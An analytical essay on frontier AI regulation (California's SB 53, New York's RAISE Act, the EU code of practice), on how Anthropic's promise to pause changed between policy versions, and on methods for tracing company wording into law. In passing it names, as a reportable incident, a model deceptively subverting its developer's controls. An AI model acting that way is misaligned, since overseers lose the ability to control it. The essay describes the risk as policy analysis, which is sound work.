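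The next bill was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days before the committee's hearing. The bill became law that month and took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it does not specify when they must withhold a model. According to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws, SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must describe in their frameworks, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside evaluators, secure their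 model weights and review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law makes a firm promise riskier to write down than a vague one. Suppose one company writes, "We will not release a model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards," and another writes, "We consider the results of outside testing when we decide on release." Both have described their approach, so both have met the duty to publish. If each then releases a model whose safeguards outside testers have just broken, the first company has violated its framework and faces a fine, while the second has complied as long as it considered the results.

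A company can also change its framework without the state's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore drop a promise fairly easily, though it would be hard to do so secretly.

The law did add several duties that help show whether a developer complies, none of which applied to Anthropic's promise in 2023. Large developers must publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against California employees who report a breach of the framework to the authorities.

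The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, began with a campaign group's accusation.

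### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York came closer to putting the pause itself into law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That October, Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that New York's proposed penalties were higher than California's. The governor and legislature then agreed on changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. METR now describes the penalties as similar to California's, and its summary of the act's duties includes no such ban on deployment. The act still requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53, and it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

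The earlier text of New York's law shows that legislators voted for a duty to withhold dangerous models and lost it in the negotiations. A reader who compared only the final New York and California laws would miss this and conclude that New York copied California with small improvements.

Illinois has since added independent audits through SB 315, which requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and publish a summary of the findings. METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could check whether a company kept a promise to pause, but would have much less to check if the company had promised only to consider the evidence.

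The European Union went furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The code's chapter on safety and security contains recognisably the same promise as in 2023. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, signatories must first take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the act by other adequate means.

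The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but before it puts a model on the European market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. The office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for one infringement, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

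A researcher will have trouble finding out whether the European clause works. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The office can ask a company for documents or negotiate changes without announcing it. If it persuaded a company to delay a model in October 2026, the public record might show only a later release date. Four months of enforcement is also a very short record.

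The European text also shows how rules and company policies influence each other. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a developer's framework, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's own survey of existing company policies. METR released it for anyone to copy. If a company adopted the template, its framework would contain some wording that began in other companies' policies and reached it through regulators or METR.

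### Anthropic's second document

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of what best practice should be. In version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal duty. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, whereas SB 53 defines the term with numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

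These are reasonable grounds for having two documents. But only the compliance framework is enforceable under SB 53, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to keep its firmest promises out of it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, accuses Anthropic of doing that. She describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and objects that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

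The first part of the accusation does not hold up well if "thinner" refers to the range of subjects. By Anthropic's account, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, as well as protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The thresholds in version 3.4 of the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, with no separate threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. SB 53 requires companies to address both, so the compliance framework is broader in this respect.

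The second part, about binding safeguards, is more serious. Anthropic says that the compliance framework "explains our approach to mitigations", and its announcement mentions no duty to withhold a model. This fits Gallagher's criticism, but a company could summarise a strict framework in the same words. Going through the framework tier by tier and marking every sentence in which Anthropic commits to applying a particular safeguard or delaying a release would settle this. If there are none, she is right. Anthropic initially made such checks harder than necessary by publishing the framework on a web portal where readers could not easily download or copy the text.

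The result also depends on which version of the voluntary policy a researcher uses for the comparison. In version 2.2, which was in force in December 2025, Anthropic still tied deployment to safeguards. Two months later it removed the general promise to pause, which narrowed the gap between the two documents by weakening the voluntary one.

The promise probably would not have survived even if Anthropic had submitted version 2.2 as its framework under SB 53. The company could still have removed the clause in February 2026 by publishing the new text with its reasons, as it did anyway. But it would have faced a possible fine for breaking the promise during the first eight weeks of the year. Gallagher's complaint about two documents is fair, but the law's bigger weakness is that companies can amend their frameworks.

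### The clause after February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make the company's decisions more transparent. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

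A duty to delay survives in an appendix on competitors. In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, it applies in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has built or will soon build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
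- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' protection, as far as it can tell.

Most critics worry about a close race in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless. Neither clause applies in that situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to decide whether either clause applies. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but every company already has that freedom.

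Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies would create similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed the main procedures. Although Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, it promised to maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections on current ones.

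| Text | Who must act | Verb | Condition | Proof required | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic | Commits to pause | Safeguards are not ready before the next level | Anthropic's own tests | No outside penalty |
| Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic | May deploy; otherwise will reduce interim risk | Model is well below the thresholds, or ASL-3 safeguards are in place | Anthropic's own assessment | No outside penalty |
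| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Large developers | Must publish and follow a framework | No duty to withhold a model unless the company writes one | Public framework and model reports; summaries to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Must publish and follow a framework | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Similar to SB 53 |
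| EU code, safety chapter (since August 2025) | Signatories | Will proceed only if the condition is met | Risks are acceptable under the company's criteria | Framework and model report sent to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Anthropic's compliance framework (December 2025) | Anthropic | Describes how it assesses and mitigates risks | Tiers of capability | The reports that SB 53 requires | Fine under SB 53 for not following it |
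| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic | Will delay | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Evidence about competitors, as judged by Anthropic | No outside penalty |

The commitment lost the most force between 2023 and 2026 through changes to its condition. The verb is nearly as firm as before, so a search for words like "may" and "consider" would underestimate the change.

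Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". On the published record, the company changed the promise before it acknowledged any situation that required a pause, so this looks like a withdrawal rather than a violation. Still, people who relied on the promise in 2023 had good reason to feel misled, because a commitment gives them very little protection if the company can cancel it just before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic still lists the Seoul pledge among its related commitments. Under that pledge, it agreed not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

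### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and works at Anthropic, gave an explanation that does not appear in the policy. In the passage Gallagher quotes, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to conclude that Anthropic's models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. If the company had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he considered it real. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

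If Karnofsky is right, the promise to follow a strict rule after a dangerous finding unintentionally gave people a reason not to make the finding. A researcher who saw Anthropic repeatedly judge its models to be below a threshold could not tell from the judgements alone whether the models were safe or the staff were under pressure.

The documents alone contained some clues to this. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published a note about the threshold for automating the work of its junior researchers. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A careful reader could have considered this alongside the burdens of crossing the threshold and suspected pressure. Gallagher cites two outsiders, Dominik Hermle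 and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

But the note fits an innocent explanation just as well, that the models were getting better and the tests were no longer hard enough. Only someone inside could report how it felt to make these decisions. Karnofsky's account became a document when he chose to publish it, but a researcher could not have found it before then.

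He is also defending a change he supported, and the claim that the old rule distorted judgement helps to justify dropping it. But a safety company's admission that its staff had a strong incentive to underrate their models is embarrassing, which makes it more believable. Interviews with people who ran the tests, especially any who disagreed with the results, would help to establish how far the pressure went. Drafts of the capability reports would also help if they showed a conclusion changing after a manager's review.

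### Telling investors about a threshold

In the autumn of 2026 the trail led to a document written for a different audience. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of one passage about AI accelerating the company's own research. (A bot shares the byline, so it is wise to check the quotations against the filings, which are public.)

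In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said it might "imminently meet" the relevant threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

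Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI, and if the automation of research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if better methods and more computing power would normally make training nine times as effective each year, they would make it 81 times as effective over two years, and the company would need to achieve that 81-fold increase in a single year.

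The measurements were very close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 8 July, Anthropic had revised the definition to exclude a case in which AI speeds up research a great deal but overall progress is constant or slowing. A language genealogy should record a rewording made so close to a possible crossing, even though the company gave a reason for it.

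Someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed the announcement. Zinner found no separate notice of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

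A false statement in this setting has different legal consequences because the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue the company if its registration statement misled them about something a reasonable investor would consider important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the legal protection for many corporate forecasts in the US does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to correct the passage quickly, which may explain why the wording changed twice in 15 days, though Zinner's comparison cannot establish the motive.

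But securities law protects investors from misleading statements, and they can win compensation only if they lose money. It does not require the company to be safe. Once Anthropic has disclosed that it may lose control over parts of its research, it is protected against claims that it hid the risk. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that securities rules assume the worst outcome is financial, which makes them a strange way to warn about a disaster that could affect everyone.

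The form also encourages a mixed message. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) led with the company's warning that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same October filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. All of this can be true, and 90 pages of risks can support both readings.

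Having met the threshold, Anthropic plans under version 3.4 to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats in the logs, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and improve its own attacks on its safeguards. It must also publish risk reports and have an outside party review them. Under version 2.2, a similar threshold came with required safeguards, so the same finding would have raised the question of whether the company had to stop. Under version 3.4, it must delay only if one of the clauses about competitors applies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve self-improving AI research, so meeting the threshold is now also part of its business plan. A company that expects such competition can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable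 model, which is the condition of the first clause.

### Did the law harden the promise or let companies define it?

According to Brookings, SB 53 replaced a patchwork of self-regulation with concrete duties and penalties. A California court can now fine Anthropic for ignoring its compliance framework, whereas in 2025 nobody could fine it for ignoring its safety policy. Gallagher also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's defence of the law, which is that not prescribing safeguards may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best ones.

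Critics answer that companies decide their own duties. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". This conclusion is too harsh, since a company must also act on the intent it discloses. But it is nearly right about the pause, because a company that discloses no intention to pause has no duty to do so.

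The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity supports the critics. It holds that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations the law is supposed to govern. Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without specifying in detail what an employer had to do. Employers set up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as signs of a law-abiding employer, and judges gradually accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues found that this deference grew in federal court opinions between 1965 and 1999.

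Anthropic and other companies had safety frameworks before any law required them, and GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which examined state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act fit that pattern, since both would have banned some deployments. The practice of publishing a separate compliance document may also be spreading. TensorFeed, a minor AI news site, reports that OpenAI published one in May 2026, but this needs better evidence. An auditor in Illinois will have to check whether each company followed its own framework, and Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass easily.

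Edelman's theory fits less well in two other respects. In her cases the law came first, and employers then worked out a response to its vague wording. In California the companies already had a response, and the legislature deliberately required them to write it down. The most important step in her theory, in which judges accept the form of compliance as proof of its substance, also depends on a body of court decisions that does not yet exist for AI frameworks. A ruling that OpenAI had complied because it read an ambiguous clause reasonably would support the theory, while a ruling against OpenAI on the plain words of the clause would count against it.

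The theory that Anthropic defined compliance so that it would be easy to meet can explain what the company left out of its legal document, but not why it removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, which California does not enforce. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for removing the promise.

Europe provides the best evidence that a commitment can keep its force when it passes into law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to hold back unsafe models, but as a signatory of the EU code of practice it must still find a model's systemic risks acceptable before it proceeds. Regulation therefore preserved, for models on the European market, a safeguard that the company had dropped from its own policy. How well this safeguard works depends heavily on how strictly the AI Office reviews each company's definition of "acceptable".

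Anthropic now argues that companies alone should not hold the power to stop a release. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes its proposal for mandatory testing, published summaries, independent checks and a public authority that could block dangerous models. Anthropic also asks Congress not to override state laws on catastrophic risk unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the proposal. Such a law would restore the 2023 condition and apply it to every leading developer. It would also give researchers new documents to look for, starting with the first order to withhold a model and the company's reply.

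## Whether shared wording proves influence

A clause in a law sometimes resembles one in a company's proposal because the company wrote the law, but two texts can also match because both copied a third, or because the subject leaves drafters few ways to phrase a rule. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* notes that a July 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act kept the basic concepts of a definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A company policy with a similar definition might therefore have drawn on the OECD's text and not on the Act. The cause of a match is occasionally on record, as with the negotiations that brought New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53, but usually it is not.

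### How software compares texts

Text reuse is wording that two documents share beyond what chance or common legal form would produce. Researchers who study American legislatures often use it to trace model bills, templates that a company or campaign group writes for legislators to adapt. They collect the template and a large number of bills, then run a program that looks for shared passages. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) suggests that a language model could now do much of this search.

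The program first splits each text into passages, either sentences or overlapping runs of, say, ten words. Sentences are easier for a person to check, but overlapping runs work better when a drafter has merged or split sentences.

It then measures how much each pair of passages overlaps. One common measure counts the words somebody would have to delete and insert to turn one passage into the other:

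similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) ÷ (total words in both passages)

If one bill contains the sentence "A developer shall publish a summary of any testing before release" and another has "may" in place of "shall", each sentence has 11 words and the change takes one deletion and one insertion. The similarity is therefore 1 − 2/22, or 91%, even though the change turns a duty into an option. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016), which introduced a program for measuring edits between drafts, warns that researchers must still decide whether the changes are meaningful. Such measures work best on successive drafts of one text, where most parts have a counterpart.

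Next the researcher removes standard legal phrases. "Notwithstanding any other law" appears in so many unrelated bills that sharing it is no evidence of influence. A program can count how many bills contain each passage and discard the common ones, but it should count only bills older than the template. Otherwise, it would mistake a template that fifty legislators copied for standard legal language and discard the best evidence of influence.

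Finally, a person reads the remaining matches. For *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), people sorted 4,721 pairs of passages into five classes of similarity, as examples for training a program to do the same. To study influence, the reader also needs to know which text came first and whether the two clauses serve the same purpose.

### Model bills in American legislatures

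Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, applied this approach to AI legislation for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. They collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 from Congress and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C. They compared these bills with three templates. One template reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software, including AI tools for hiring. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that circulates model laws.

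The researchers split the texts into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. They counted a template sentence as matched if it scored at least 80% against some part of a bill, and called a bill "highly similar" if it matched at least ten sentences.

| Template | When it was final or public | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, New York and Massachusetts 2 each; Washington state 1 |
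| Workday | March 2024, through a news report | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Washington state, Oklahoma and Rhode Island 1 each |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills were highly similar to any of these templates, so the templates explain little of AI legislation as a whole. But a few matches are very strong. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence, except that it lacks the section on data security. The Lawyers' Committee had published the template nine months earlier and endorsed the bill, so copying is by far the best explanation.

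The dates make other matches harder to interpret. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee template, which came out only in December of that year. Their sponsors may have seen an early draft, but it is at least as likely that the template's wording came from those bills or older ones. If either of the 2024 bills matched to ALEC came before August, ALEC may have copied it. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Workday, because they do not know when legislators first saw its template and three of the similar bills date from 2023. One of the 2024 bills may also be based on an earlier bill. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, described a California bill on automated decisions, apparently one that Workday supported, as the reintroduction of a bill that failed in 2023.

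Reporting can show part of how wording reached a bill. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found wording close to Workday's in bills from six states in March 2024. In Connecticut, the sponsor, Senator James Maroney, said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill. That is the most direct evidence of contact over the model bill in any of the six states, yet Connecticut's bill fell below the ACLU study's threshold. Maroney was still revising the bill when he spoke to The Record, and the study analysed only the latest version of each bill. It also shortened bills of more than 5,000 words, keeping the passages around terms such as "artificial intelligence". Either choice might explain the missing match, or the bill may have shared fewer than ten sentences with the model bill.

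Illinois, by contrast, had three similar bills, more than any other state, but Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance there. A sponsor in Illinois could have taken Workday's wording from a legislator in another state without dealing with the company, or even knowing that the wording was Workday's. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington state bill, told The Record that he had worked with Workday and other technology companies and had also spoken to the legislator behind California's bill. Maroney convened a group of legislators from many states to make their bills more consistent.

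Counting sentences also weights them equally. Critics quoted by The Record objected mainly to one line, which limits the rules to tools a company has developed, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. An employer could avoid the rules by saying a person makes the final choice. A bill might copy only that line, fall far below the threshold, and still give Workday what it most wanted.

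### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

In Europe, the best evidence of what a company asked for came from freedom of information requests to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Perrigo (2023) used them to obtain a white paper that OpenAI had sent in September 2022 to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. In the *TIME* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo reported that OpenAI had proposed several amendments that later appeared in "the final text" of the AI Act.

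That text was the European Parliament's negotiating position, not the final law. Members adopted it on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an official summary, shows that they then sent it back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. Perrigo mentions these negotiations but still calls the text final. The adopted law is Regulation 2024/1689, published on 12 July 2024. The official edition of the June 2023 amendments, listed under European Parliament (2024), appeared only in January 2024, so a researcher who sorted the drafts by publication date would put this one seven months too late.

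In the white paper, OpenAI made four main requests:

- **General-purpose AI.** A Council draft exempted providers that had ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI said this exception would encourage companies not to look for misuse. It proposed that providers keep the exemption if they assessed the possibility of misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it.
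- **AI-generated content.** A draft in Parliament would have classed systems as high risk if they produced text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated". OpenAI wanted to rely on the Act's labelling rules instead.
- **Safety updates.** Providers should be able to make a system safer without going through a new official assessment each time.
- **Hiring and education.** The high-risk list should focus on uses with a "material impact" on someone's opportunities, so that it would not cover drafting a job advertisement or an exam question.

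The clause on AI-generated content was gone by June 2023. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. But Competition Policy International's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments To AI Act* shows that a similar provision was still in a compromise text of 6 February 2023, about five months after the white paper. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between those two documents. The Japan Times (2023) reported that by mid-April members of Parliament were racing to update their rules because of the interest in ChatGPT. The committee text of May 2023, described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, required developers of generative models to disclose that AI had produced the content. This was close to OpenAI's preferred solution, but it was also an obvious choice for legislators who were already rewriting the rules.

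The evidence also doesn't show that the white paper reached Parliament, which controlled this clause. Perrigo's documents show that OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council. The company may well have lobbied members of Parliament too, or an official may have passed the paper on, but a researcher would need evidence of one or the other before crediting the paper with the deletion.

The dates weaken another of the article's examples even more. Perrigo wrote that after September 2022 the Act gained an exemption for systems that merely help a person to decide. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Yet the Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), dated 17 June, had already offered governments this option. AI that supplied information for a human decision would be high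 risk only if its output could lead to a significant risk or adverse impact. Under the Council's July draft, the test was whether the output was "purely accessory" to the decision, and Agence Europe reported that this test drew on work by an EU expert group and the OECD.

OpenAI cited a Council draft of 15 July in its white paper, so it was responding to the Council's proposals. The white paper cannot have given the Council the idea, although it may have helped the idea survive. OpenAI's staff had also met Commission officials in June 2022, but the meeting record quoted by Perrigo describes only a general worry that too many systems would count as high risk. Perrigo may have meant Parliament's version, which did come after the white paper. Inside Privacy reports that under Parliament's February 2023 amendments, listed uses would be high risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm.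 That wording is at least as close to the Council's options paper as to anything OpenAI wrote.

Several other parties wanted much the same thing as OpenAI on general-purpose AI. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that apply AI to risky uses, according to Perrigo. The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) argued that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It also welcomed the clarification of "purely accessory". Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) dates the non-paper to 24 October, a month or so after OpenAI's paper. Parliament gave powerful general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties. This combined pressure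 quite plausibly had an effect, but it is much harder to say what OpenAI's seven pages added to it.

Perrigo reports OpenAI's request on safety updates but mentions no resulting change, and quotes no sentence that passed from the white paper into the Act. A researcher could look for one, since OpenAI supplied replacement wording for two of its requests. Even without a text match, the article clearly establishes that OpenAI privately sought lighter duties in Europe less than a year before its chief executive toured the world calling for regulation. OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request.

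### Process tracing

Political scientists weigh clues like these in a single case using a method called process tracing. The researcher writes down the rival explanations, then asks how likely each clue would be if each explanation were true. A clue that would probably turn up either way is weak evidence. The disappearance of the clause on AI-generated content is such a clue, because legislators might have removed it after ChatGPT appeared whether or not they had read OpenAI's paper.

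Some evidence can rule out an explanation. A text cannot have inspired an earlier one, so the options paper of June 2022 is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI's September paper produced the exemption. Other evidence rarely appears unless the explanation is true. For example, Maroney would have had little reason to say he had considered Workday's model bill if he had not.

Some researchers put numbers on this. Suppose that a regulator's rule contains an unusual phrase from a company's proposal. All the figures in this example are invented. Before comparing the texts, the researcher thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the company influenced the rule. The researcher also thinks a match of this kind is three times likelier with influence than without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then works as follows:

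odds after the clue = odds before the clue × how many times likelier the clue is under influence

The starting odds of influence are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by three gives odds of 1.29. The match therefore raises the probability of influence from 0.30 to 1.29 ÷ 2.29, or about 0.56, which is slightly more likely than not.

The researcher then finds a private memo, written weeks before the first draft, in which a regulatory official recommends the company's proposal and uses the same rare phrase. Suppose that, given the match in wording, such a memo is 20 times more likely if the proposal influenced the draft than if it didn't. The odds of influence then rise to 25.7 to 1, and the probability to 0.96.

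In 10,000 such cases, the company would have influenced the rule in 3,000 and not in the other 7,000. If a match appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, there are 1,800 matches with influence and 1,400 without. If the memo then turns up in 40% of the 1,800 and 2% of the 1,400, that leaves 720 cases with influence and 28 without. The company therefore influenced the rule in 720 of the 748 cases that have both a match and the memo, a proportion of 0.96.

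The result depends heavily on the words "given the match". Suppose the company and the regulator had both attended a workshop whose organisers circulated a draft containing the phrase. The official could have picked up both the idea and the phrase there, rather than from the company. The workshop would then explain both the match and the memo, so the two clues would not be independent. If the memo would appear in 20% of the 1,400 cases without influence, instead of 2%, that makes 280 cases, and the probability of influence falls to 720 out of 1,000, or 0.72. If the memo is equally likely with or without influence, it does not change the probability.

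| How much likelier the memo is under influence, given the match | Final probability, starting from 0.30 | Final probability, starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 5 times | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Equally likely | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real law, and a figure like 0.96 looks much more precise than it is. The exercise is still useful because the researcher has to state how often the clue would appear without any influence, which accusations of copying usually leave out. It also shows what to look for next. In this example, the workshop's papers would be more useful evidence than a second matching sentence.

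### Paraphrase, deletion and changed meaning

Software that compares wording will miss a paraphrase. OpenAI described a system that "supports the human decision maker as an assistant", while the Council asked whether the output was "purely accessory" to a human decision. The ideas are close, but the phrases share almost no words. A language model that searches by meaning might connect them, though it would probably also return many texts whose drafters reached the same idea on their own.

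Comparing wording can also miss deletions. Workday endorsed California's bill after legislators had removed a provision letting citizens sue, according to Fortune (2024). Workday's template doesn't give workers a right to sue either, so comparing it with the amended bill doesn't show the deletion. As with the deleted duty to test in the Larkfield example, only an earlier draft shows the change. Even then, the timing of Workday's endorsement doesn't prove why legislators removed the provision.

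Words can also stay the same while their legal effect changes. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants. The Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA* reproduces a draft in which the "purely accessory" test, which exempts some listed software from the high-risk category, is in a separate article. A program that compared only the list before and after the test was added could report a perfect match, even though some hiring software would no longer be high risk.

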